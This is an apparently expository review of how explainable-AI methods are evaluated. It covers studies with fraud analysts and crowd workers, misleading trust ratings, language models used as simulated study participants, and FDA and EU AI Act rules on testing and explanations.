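The analysts review online purchases that are hard for a fraud model to classify, and accept or decline each one. Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 such purchases from November 2019. They already knew which purchases were fraudulent when they made the selection, and chose them so that half were. Three analysts reviewed them in three stages.

In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details of each payment, such as the shipping address and the time since the last transaction. In the second, they also saw the model's risk score. In the last, they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a tool for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features that most affected the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it.

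| What the analysts saw | Payments | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

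The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to about chance. The drop was statistically significant only at the researchers' fairly loose 10% threshold (p = .08). They suggest the score misled the analysts because the model's predictions were uncertain for all of these payments.

With explanations, the analysts were 5 to 9 points more accurate than with the score alone. Jesus and colleagues write in their abstract that all three methods improved accuracy over the score, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. The analysts also saw the explanations last, after two rounds of practice.

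The result also depends on the share of payments that were fraudulent, which was half in this test. If only 10% had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught the same share of fraud and declined the same share of honest payments, their accuracy would have been about 79% with the details alone, 75% with the score, and 81% to 84% with explanations. Explanations would then have looked better than the details alone, because analysts who saw explanations declined fewer honest payments.

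These figures are only an illustration, because analysts may behave differently when fraud is rare. Accuracy is also a flawed measure here, since an analyst who approved every payment would be right 90% of the time and catch no fraud.

### A second test that counted money

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tried to bring the experiment closer to the analysts' real work. Accuracy treats a missed fraud of $20 and one of $2,000 as equally bad, so they replaced it with "percent dollar regret":

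percent dollar regret = 1 − (revenue realized ÷ revenue possible)

The possible revenue is what the shop would have earned if the analysts had decided every reviewed payment correctly. If that is $10,000 and their actual decisions bring in $9,000, the regret is 0.10, or 10%.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also increased the number of payments to 500 per condition. They kept the three explanation methods and the two conditions without explanations, and added two conditions in which the explanations were random or irrelevant.

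Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, recalculated the main results from the same data.

| What the analysts saw | Share of possible revenue lost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Details and score | 9.2% | 6.8% to 11.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 7.8% to 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 8.1% to 11.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 8.7% to 14.5% |

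No explanation method did better than the score alone. A company that read only the first experiment might have added explanations to its score to try to recover lost accuracy, but the second experiment gives no reason to do so. Amarasinghe and colleagues warn that "seemingly trivial experimental design choices can yield misleading conclusions".

The two results conflict less than this suggests, because the earlier gain could have been due to chance. The second result doesn't prove that explanations are useless, because a rough calculation from the intervals shows that SHAP could have saved about a quarter of the lost revenue or increased the loss by about a third. Several things also changed between the experiments, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the difference in results.

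### What three analysts can show

Reviewing more payments gives a better estimate of how explanations affect these three analysts, but is little help in estimating the effect on others. If the effect of SHAP varied between analysts with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the 95% interval for the average effect on analysts in general would extend about 10 points either way, even if each of the three reviewed an unlimited number of payments.

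The analysts' employer can still learn a lot from such a study, because it tested the people who will use the explanations. Another bank has different analysts, customers and a different model, so the main lesson for it is not to assume that explanations will help.

Researchers can overgeneralize from null results as easily as from positive ones. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe the fraud experiment and one other project, and conclude that existing methods "are not useful for decision-making". That claim is too broad, even though they cite other studies with similar findings. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions.

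### Guessing the AI's answer or making a decision

Few researchers can recruit fraud analysts, and many also replace the real decision with a proxy task, an artificial exercise that is easier to run, such as predicting the AI's answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether a proxy task gives the same results as a real decision.

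US crowd workers saw 24 photos of meals, each with a simulated AI's judgment of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI misjudged a quarter of the meals. It explained half of its answers with four photos of meals it considered similar, and the rest with a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

In one experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's advice with explanations, 19 had the advice alone and 18 had no AI.

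| Measure | Predicting the AI: photos / ingredients | Judging the meal: photos / ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 / 3.40 | 3.44 / 3.68 |
| Share who preferred each | 62% / 38% | 37% / 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% / 41% | 63% / 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred explanations based on photos, while people who made the decision trusted and preferred those based on ingredients. A developer who relied on the prediction task would have picked the explanation that people making the decision liked less.

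That would have been the better choice for catching mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people judging the meals were right 15 points more often with photos than with ingredients (p = .01), even though they trusted the ingredients more. The proxy task didn't show this difference, because people performed the same there with both kinds of explanation. Preferences on the proxy task therefore didn't predict preferences on the real task, which in turn didn't predict how well people performed on it.

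Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the results reversed because people paid different amounts of attention to the explanations in the two tasks. People on the proxy task had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding. People judging a meal could accept the AI's advice without studying the explanation, and may have taken a demanding explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

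They also asked 11 people to think aloud as they judged the meals. Eight preferred the photos, as people on the proxy task had. Talking about an explanation may have made them pay more attention to it. If so, thinking aloud, a common method in user studies, changes the behavior it is meant to observe. But most of the 11 were graduate students rather than crowd workers, which could also explain the result.

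The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, which makes the reversal more convincing than most findings of this kind. Their claim that explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74% is weaker, because the published statistics imply that they analysed 2,016 answers as if each came from a different person. Only 84 people gave those answers, and 19 of them saw no explanation.

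Judging photos of food for a fee is still quite different from choosing one's own lunch. Ziadeh and Knoche point out that people with no stake or experience in a task make less effort, so they may not behave like the system's intended users.

### Persuading people to trust a discriminatory model

"Trust junk" is material in an explanation that increases trust without helping anyone judge the model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested its effect with a model that nobody should have trusted. The model predicted that, among law graduates taking the bar exam, every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

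This rule was right 93.7% of the time because most candidates in the data had passed. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right more often, 94.8% of the time.

The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, which left 83 crowd workers from Prolific in three groups. Each person saw eight candidates and judged whether each one would pass.

- **Baseline (28 people):** the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model.
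- **Model (27 people):** the same, with statistics about the model's accuracy.
- **Everything (28 people):** all of this, with charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates.

The added information was true, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide this.

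Average trust scores rose from 16.8 in the Baseline group to 20.1 in the Model group and 25.3 in the Everything group. Only the difference between Baseline and Everything was statistically significant. People in the Everything group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. Agreement rose by about as much when the model was wrong as overall, so the extra information did not help people tell good predictions from bad ones.

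The evidence that it also made the model seem fairer is weaker. Correll and colleagues asked four questions about fairness and found a significant difference only on race, where average ratings were 3.9 out of 7 in the Baseline group and 4.8 in each of the others (p = .035). That difference would not be significant after correcting for four tests. Of the 28 people in the Baseline group, 12 mentioned problems with race or gender in their written answers, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group fully worked out the rule.

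No group saw a useful explanation, such as a chart showing that race and gender were the only features that affected the model's predictions, so the experiment can't show whether such an explanation would have made people trust the model less. The groups were also small, and lawyers or admissions staff might have been more suspicious.

Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who measures success by stated trust. A developer who ran this experiment to find the most trusted display would have chosen the one with the most junk, and could have reported that it raised trust by half. The model was the same in every condition, so none of that extra trust was warranted.

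### What a trust rating can be used for

Many researchers still use trust ratings this way. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants judged loan applications with an AI's help, and their average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.22 with interactive ones. The increase may reflect good explanations, but trust junk could also produce it.

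Recruiting professionals does not by itself make a user study good evidence that an explanation helps people do their work. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) reports that 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated a new kind of explanation above a list of features, and treats this as confirmation that the method is ready for use in audits. These ratings do not show whether the explanations helped the professionals catch more crime, which an auditor would also want to know.

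Ratings can also miss a real benefit, so a team that relies on them alone might abandon a method that works. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on significantly improved their performance, but a survey afterwards found no difference between those explanations, empty ones and no explanation.

High trust can be a sign that people are checking less. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, participants who trusted the AI more used its explanations slightly more often (a correlation of .26) and the underlying evidence slightly less often (−.29). One participant wrote that they didn't trust the AI "so had to check what it claimed", and a fact-checking organization would probably want more checking of this kind.

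Ratings and performance sometimes agree. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied software that detects brief awakenings during sleep. Participants put the most trust in the version they also found most useful. But one participant who thought the AI was 95% correct performed poorly with it.

Ratings are better evidence about whether people will use a system. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes software that looks for bank accounts used to move stolen money. Analysts found its SHAP charts slow to interpret and said written summaries let them form a first opinion faster. A developer needs to know this, because an explanation that analysts ignore cannot help them. The developer would still have to check the analysts' decisions to find out whether the summaries improve them.

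Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, list ways to observe reliance directly. Researchers can let participants bet points on the AI, delegate part of a task to it, or answer first and then switch to its answer. These methods don't need a questionnaire, but reliance can also be a misleading measure, since trust junk increased both agreement and stated trust.

### When a simplified study is enough

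Realistic studies take a lot of resources. The fraud analysts had to take time from their normal work, and researchers who can run only one such study can test only a few explanation methods. Buçinca and colleagues accept that insisting on realistic tasks could slow the field. Simplified studies also give researchers more control. Correll and colleagues could build a model with a known flaw and vary only the display, which a company could hardly do with real candidates.

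Chen and Talwalkar recommend starting with tests that take few resources and using the results to choose which methods to study in tests that take more. They had people match documents as a stand-in for choosing reviewers for scientific papers. Participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made worse decisions than those who saw no highlights, though most found the highlights helpful. Highlights designed for the task worked better, so the researchers plan to test those in a more realistic setting.

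Some early checks need no participants. Martin and colleagues trained a separate model to detect fraud from the information the analysts had seen. It lost between 7.1% and 10.3% of possible revenue with explanations and 9.7% without them, and the intervals overlapped. If an explanation doesn't help a model, it probably won't help an analyst either, although it might still draw a person's attention to something the model would have found anyway. Martin and colleagues say their method doesn't replace a user study.

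Researchers can also watch people do the task without explanations, which takes little effort. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends this because researchers can then choose explanations that supply what people were missing.

A simplified study can support the claim that people can follow an explanation when they have to pay attention to it. It can also show that a problem is possible, as the trust junk experiment did, or that a display is so hard to read that it needs redesigning. It cannot show that a method will improve decisions at work, where people can ignore the explanation and mistakes have different consequences.

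Whether crowd workers can stand in for the real users depends on the users' role. Stumpf and colleagues think crowd workers could reasonably play job applicants, but that hiring managers would be harder to imitate. By the same reasoning, a bank could test a refusal letter on crowd workers, since many of them will have applied for credit. To test a screen meant for its loan officers, the bank would need to have the officers themselves use it on a normal mix of applications, and measure the money lost through bad loans and wrongly refused applications.

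## Replacing study participants with language models

Loan officers and other professionals rarely have time for experiments, and most papers on explanation methods include no test on people. Some researchers have therefore tried giving the study to a language model. The model receives what a participant would have seen, such as a refusal letter with a counterfactual explanation, followed by the study's questions. The prompt may also include a persona, a short description of the person to imitate, such as a 58-year-old shop worker who has never studied computing. The researchers collect many answers and analyse them as if people had given them.

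### Seven models repeat one experiment

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated an experiment by the psychologists Celar and Byrne. The original participants read an app's predictions about a familiar subject (whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving) or an unfamiliar one (whether an unknown chemical was safe). Each prediction came with either a counterfactual explanation or a causal one, which gave the reason for the prediction. They rated how helpful 16 explanations were, predicted the app's output for 16 new cases and said how confident they were.

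Seven language models then did the same tasks. The prompts did not describe a particular person, so the simulated participants differed only in case order and the randomness of the model's output.

For each of the three measures, the researchers tested whether familiarity mattered, whether the type of explanation mattered, and whether the two interacted. The best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, each matched the human result in six of these nine tests. Qwen matched it in all three tests on predicting the app's output. All seven models did worst on confidence.

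Six out of nine is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that language models can replicate most of the original study's conclusions. Someone who tossed a coin for each result would get at least six right about a quarter of the time, and at least one of seven such people would do so about 87% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, which also had to get the direction of an effect right. Still, the researchers could identify the best models only because they already had the human results.

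Agreement was also generally higher when the models had access to their earlier answers, and averaging several runs raised it in 11 of 14 comparisons. But averaging removes variation between answers, so it seems poorly suited to imitating a varied group of people.

### Fourteen models and five studies

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 14 models and adapted versions of five human studies. The test checked only whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had, because earlier work suggested that models reproduce rankings better than exact scores.

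- **Teaching:** which explanations best helped people learn a rule about blood alcohol.
- **Reliance:** which kind of AI help led to the most accurate guesses about people's incomes.
- **Films:** which explanations of a recommendation made people want to see the film.
- **Model improvement:** which of three displays best helped 70 healthcare professionals improve a diabetes model.
- **Loan changes:** whether rejected applicants in Japan were less willing to make larger changes to get a loan.

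The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table shows four of the models and the average for all 14.

| Model | Teaching | Reliance | Films | Model improvement | Loan changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
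| Claude 4.8 Opus | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | −0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Average of 14 models | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

Random rankings would give an average ρ of about 0, so the models clearly did better than chance overall. Single results are much less informative. The teaching, reliance and model-improvement studies each compared three conditions, which can be ranked in only six ways, and a random ranking would give a positive ρ half the time.

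A model can also make an important mistake and still score a ρ of 0.5. In the reliance study, people did best when they saw similar past cases, next best with no AI, and worst with feature scores. A model that swapped the first two would score 0.5. A developer who trusted its ranking would drop the explanation that had helped people most.

No model was reliably best. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human ranking exactly in two studies but got a negative score in another, and GPT-5 mini did better overall than the newer GPT-5.5. Many of these differences may be due to chance, because the intervals around the scores are wide, and they would be wider if they accounted for uncertainty in the human rankings. In the teaching study, for example, people's accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither, so another group of people might have produced a different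 ranking.

The models did not always do the same task as the people. For the teaching study, Kenny and colleagues gave the models an invented rule about unnamed features instead of the blood alcohol formula, because the models had probably seen that formula in training. The loan column shows how strongly the models preferred smaller changes, not how well they agreed with human ratings. The Japanese participants preferred smaller changes only moderately, so a higher figure is not necessarily closer to how people behaved.

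### When a ranking survives

A model can give the wrong scores and still get the ranking right. Kenny and colleagues compare this to two faulty thermometers that still show which of two rooms is warmer. Suppose people's average ratings of explanations A and B are h(A) and h(B), and the model's averages differ from these by errors e(A) and e(B). The model is certain to preserve the order if

|e(A) − e(B)| < |h(A) − h(B)|.

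Suppose people rate A at 5.0 and B at 4.4. If the model rates A 1.0 too high and B 0.8 too high, it gives them 6.0 and 5.2, and A still ranks higher. If it rates A 0.2 too high and B 1.0 too high, it gives them 5.2 and 5.4, and B ranks higher. The order changes here because the two errors differ by more than the 0.6 gap between people's ratings, and the larger error favours B. If the larger error favoured A, A would still rank higher.

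Researchers have to test people to check this condition, because they cannot know the errors otherwise. They can guess that larger human differences are safer, and the data give some support. Across 26 pairs of conditions, more of the 14 models reproduced the human order when the gap between people's averages was larger (ρ = 0.54). But large gaps are also the ones that a small, fairly cheap study of people could detect.

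Collecting more answers from a model makes its ranking more stable, but that ranking may still differ from people's. With 100 answers, the researchers recovered about 93% of the pairwise orderings they got from all of a model's answers, and with 300, about 97%.

### Whose answers the model reproduces

In the loan example, the average gain of 8 points combined a gain of 12 among the technically trained three-quarters of the sample with a loss of 4 among everyone else. Now suppose a language model predicts a gain of 8 points for everyone. It is 4 points too low for trained people and 12 points too high for the rest, but across the sample these errors cancel out exactly:

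(0.75 × −4) + (0.25 × 12) = 0.

If tested against the study's average, the model would match it exactly. But it would predict a gain of 8 points for the bank's customers, who would lose 2.4 points.

Testing a model against an unrepresentative study can even lead researchers to choose the wrong model. A second model that correctly predicted the effect on the bank's customers would seem to be off by more than 10 points, because the study's participants differed from those customers. Researchers who chose the closest match to the study would discard the model the bank needed. Most human studies available for such tests have the gaps described earlier, so a close match is mainly evidence that a model can predict how crowd workers, students and Americans respond.

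Kenny and colleagues did not test whether models reproduce subgroup effects. Within each study, their prompts gave every simulated participant the same role, such as a participant with "some technical machine learning knowledge" or a human applying for a loan. The loan prompt did not mention Japan, although the original participants were Japanese. The researchers point out that variation in human answers has two parts:

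total variation = average variation within each person + variation between people.

The variation in one model's answers to a repeated question is not evidence that the model has captured the differences between people.

Personas are supposed to supply those differences. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, tested them against data from 522 Americans who had rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some participants had also seen an AI's accuracy label for each headline. The researchers gave three models the same headlines and labels, along with each participant's politics and, where available, details like age and education.

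| | Gap between ratings of own side's and other side's headlines | Variation explained by the label | Variation explained by differences in the label's effect between political groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.2% | negligible |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 0 | 16.8% | 1.1% |

All three models got the direction of the label's average effect right, but only GPT-5.2 came close to its size. The label affected liberals, moderates and conservatives slightly differently (last column). This difference almost disappeared in GPT-5.2's answers and was exaggerated in those of Gemma and Llama. Both are small models, and a newer one might do better, but a researcher who had only simulated answers could not tell in which direction those answers were wrong.

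The same model can understate a real difference between groups and also produce a false one. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), women found videos more stimulating than men did, but age made no significant difference. Two models given the participants' profiles produced answers with a smaller difference between men and women and a false one between younger and older people. A company that relied on those answers might have designed separate versions for age groups that responded similarly.

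*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with a wider range of people. It recruited participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in each group, to complete tasks with an AI agent, and concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for them.

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP and LIME, under the persona of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. Its ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings overall (ρ = .693), but this does not show that the end-user persona answers as real end users would. The researchers say they do not treat the model's ratings as a direct substitute for people's.

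### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Simulated answers can look realistic both for participants who see an explanation and for those who don't, and still give the wrong estimate of the explanation's effect. Li and Ji (2026) tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on climate messages.

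On a scale of 0 to 100, three language models' predictions of individual people's answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, about the same as simple regressions fitted to human data (23 to 24). But the language models' predictions of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the accuracy of the predicted answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the predicted effects (a correlation of 0.10).

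When the researchers tried to make the simulated answers more realistic by choosing the prompt that best reproduced individual answers, the error in the estimated effect grew in eight of nine cases.

The models also overstated how consistent people's behaviour is with their beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among people and 0.39 in one model's answers. If models do the same in studies of explanations, simulated participants who say they trust a system will also tend to follow its advice. Such a study could miss one of the main problems in this field, that people's ratings often fail to predict their decisions.

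The three models were small and fairly old, and the messages were not explanations of AI. Still, the result is a good reason to compare simulated effects with real ones, rather than only checking whether the answers look human.

### What validation can justify

A common approach is to show that a language model matches people in one study and then use it alone in similar ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that this cannot justify firm conclusions about people, because nothing guarantees that the model's errors will stay small or be unrelated to the traits under study.

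They also review evidence that the errors are often systematic. In a replication of 156 experiments in psychology and management, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. The models reproduced far fewer effects in experiments on sensitive subjects like race and gender, and other studies found that they were less accurate about older people and disadvantaged groups. When models imitated members of a particular group, their answers tended to resemble what outsiders expected the group to say. User studies often lack people from these same groups, so simulation is least accurate for the people it would be most useful to simulate.

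A better-founded approach, statistical calibration, combines simulated answers with a smaller number of real ones. In its simplest form, the calculation is

corrected estimate = model's estimate for everyone − (model's estimate for the people tested − their actual result).

Suppose a bank tests a refusal letter on 200 randomly chosen customers, and 60% understand it. A language model given descriptions of those customers predicts that 68% would understand it, and it predicts 70% for 10,000 other customers. The model's prediction was 8 points too high for the people tested, so subtracting 8 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

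This works even with a biased model, as long as the people tested represent the population or the researchers can reweight them to match it. If the 200 were crowd workers, the calculation would correct the model towards crowd workers. If none of them were pensioners, the researchers would have no evidence about the model's errors for pensioners.

The gains so far are also modest. One team added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones and got at most the precision that 11,275 human decisions would have given. This narrows the confidence interval by at most about 6%, which may not be worth the extra work.

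### Scores that need no readers

Many researchers compute a score for each explanation instead of using participants. A common score is faithfulness, or correctness, which measures how well an explanation matches the model's actual reasoning. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more correct explanations help people understand a model better in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*

The researchers invented a classifier so that they would know the right explanation. Each participant saw jagged lines containing a peak or a dip that determined the classifier's answer. Coloured highlighting showed where to look, but the researchers varied its position so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, 200 people predicted the classifier's answers for 20 new lines, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

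| Correctness of the explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People did clearly worse at 70% correctness than at 100%, but lowering it further to 55% made little difference. The study was too small to determine whether 85% was worse than 100%. A developer who raised a method's correctness score from 55% to 70% could therefore report a large technical improvement that barely helped readers.

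Even when the explanations were 100% correct, only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the predictions right, and many others did little better than guessing. Baer and colleagues could not explain the difference. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and lived in the UK or the US, so the share of people who benefit could be quite different among the general public. A correctness score can't be used to estimate that share, because it is the same whoever reads the explanation.

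The score is still useful as a minimum requirement. At 70% and 55% correctness, about four in ten participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but as a group they could barely predict its answers. Their ratings alone would not have shown how poor the explanations were.

### Where simulation is useful

Simulating participants with a language model is much cheaper than recruiting people, and researchers can repeat it as often as they like. Simulation is most useful before a study begins. For example, Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest using models to check explanations of brain scans before asking busy clinicians to judge them. The clinicians would still have to take part, since a model cannot show whether they would trust the system.

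A model can also help find badly worded questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that creates 50 personas and looks for signs that they interpret a question differently. When the personas disagree, the researchers look at the question again, which takes a few minutes if the warning is false. They do not treat any one persona's answer as evidence about people.

Using a model to choose which explanations to test on people is riskier. If 10 of 100 designs help, and a model has both rates from the replication of 156 experiments, it would produce significant effects for about 8 of the 10 useful designs and about 75 of the 90 useless ones. Only about a tenth of the designs with significant effects would work, the same as if the researchers had chosen at random. Those are the highest rates reported, and one model may not have both, but a significant result from simulated participants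 is still weak evidence that a design works. Using the model to rank the designs makes more sense, especially if they are very different from each other. The researchers can also include a few low-ranked designs in the human study to check whether the model ranked useful ones too low.

A simulation will probably miss some problems entirely. Many of Spillner and colleagues' participants barely looked at the explanations, but a language model processes all the text it is given. Its training may also have covered feature scores, so it could rate as clear an explanation that would confuse most loan applicants.

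## What the law asks of tests and explanations

A regulator who wants people to understand an explanation can ask the company to test it on them beforehand, or can require an explanation and judge it afterwards if somebody complains. US regulators of medical devices take the first approach, and the European Union mostly takes the second.

### Fifteen people from each group of users

In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers finish development with a validation test. In this test, people use the final version of the device in realistic conditions while observers look for mistakes that could cause serious harm. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

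FDA considers it most important that test participants represent the device's intended users. It recommends at least 15 participants, or at least 15 from each group if the device has distinct groups of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device or have traits that would probably affect how they use it, such as children and adults, or health professionals and lay users. FDA tells manufacturers to concentrate on traits that could matter for their device, such as age, literacy, poor eyesight or medical specialty. Participants should live in the United States, and the manufacturer's own employees should almost never take part.

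Suppose a company sells AI for reading chest X-rays to both radiologists and emergency doctors. A fifth of emergency doctors misread its explanations in a dangerous way, and no radiologist does. If the company tests 12 radiologists and three emergency doctors, it has a 49% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. With 15 emergency doctors, the chance is 96%.

The FDA also rejects thinking aloud during a validation test because people do not do it in normal use. That seems wise, since Buçinca and colleagues suspected that talking about explanations made their participants pay more attention to them.

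FDA revised the guidance in August 2026. The consultancy Research Collective reports that FDA listed three changes: new definitions, a shorter documentation section and the removal of a model report. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) confirms that FDA still expects representative users from each distinct group. The minimum of 15 therefore appears to stand.

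### What 15 people can and cannot reveal

If a share p of users make a certain error, each randomly chosen participant avoids it with probability 1 − p. All n participants avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For an error that affects one user in ten, 15 participants give 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79%.

| Share of users who make the error | 5 participants | 15 participants | 30 participants |
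|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 96% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

Fifteen people are enough to find most common errors but will usually miss an error that affects one user in a hundred, however serious it is. A manufacturer would need 299 participants for a 95% chance of seeing that error. If none of the 15 makes a particular error, as many as 18% of users could still make it.

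The FDA bases its minimum on a study by Faulkner (2003), in which 60 people with varying experience tried out a piece of software. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and 90% at worst. Samples of five found 86% on average, but one found only 55%. These figures slightly overstate how much the samples would find, because a problem counted as known only if it had come up among the 60. An error that affects one user in a hundred would probably not have come up, so missing it would not have counted against the smaller samples.

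FDA notes that the published formulas for such calculations assume every user is equally likely to run into a problem, when in reality this depends on the person's skills and the setting. It therefore describes validation testing as mainly qualitative. The aim is to find and fix the part of the design that caused an error, rather than measure how often the error occurs.

In one of its hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who avoided the error say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again. It doesn't need to know whether 10% or 30% of nurses would have made the mistake, because five people's experience is enough to justify the change.

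The same test is almost useless for measuring an average effect. With 15 people in each arm of an experiment, each judging one application, the margin of error would be about 36 percentage points, three times the largest effect in the loan example. A validation test also normally has no second arm, because everyone uses the final design. It can show that an explanation misleads some doctors, but not whether doctors would do better without it.

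### Which explanations a device test would cover

FDA's recommendations apply to everything users see, hear or touch, which would include an explanation on a screen. The validation test should cover all "critical tasks", which could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care, if done wrongly or not at all. One of FDA's examples is reading a display to judge a patient's condition. If doctors are supposed to use a heatmap to decide whether to overrule an AI, misreading it could easily lead to the wrong treatment, so the manufacturer should have evidence that doctors can read it.

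This would not apply to an explanation that nobody needs for a critical task. It also would not apply to explanations for most patients, because FDA defines a user as someone who operates or handles the device. That includes a diabetic who uses a glucose meter at home, but not a patient whose X-ray goes through an AI system.

Manufacturers do not always have to send FDA the results. In May 2026 the agency issued separate guidance on what to submit, which FDA staff explained at a town hall, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). Manufacturers must submit new test data only for some devices with critical tasks, depending on factors such as how complicated the device is and whether people have made mistakes with similar ones. In one example, a company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut, without changing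 what users see. It needs to submit only a conclusion and a short summary.

This is sensible for software that only marks lesions, but it could be a gap for software that also explains its results, since a new algorithm may highlight different things for different reasons while the screen looks the same. However, FDA staff stressed that the submission categories determine only the paperwork, and that manufacturers should still decide whether a change needs testing. An official could ask whether the explanations had changed along with the algorithm.

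### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or parts of products, that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness and choosing job applicants.

Article 13 sets out what a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, must do for the organization that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. The provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply clear instructions. A bank that buys a credit model should therefore get enough information to interpret the scores. Article 13 gives the bank's applicants nothing directly, but an online guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article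 86*, points out that the bank will need the provider's instructions to explain its decisions to them.

Article 86 gives applicants their own right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision about someone on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A patient would not normally have this right over an AI diagnosis, because medical devices are high-risk under a different part of the Act.

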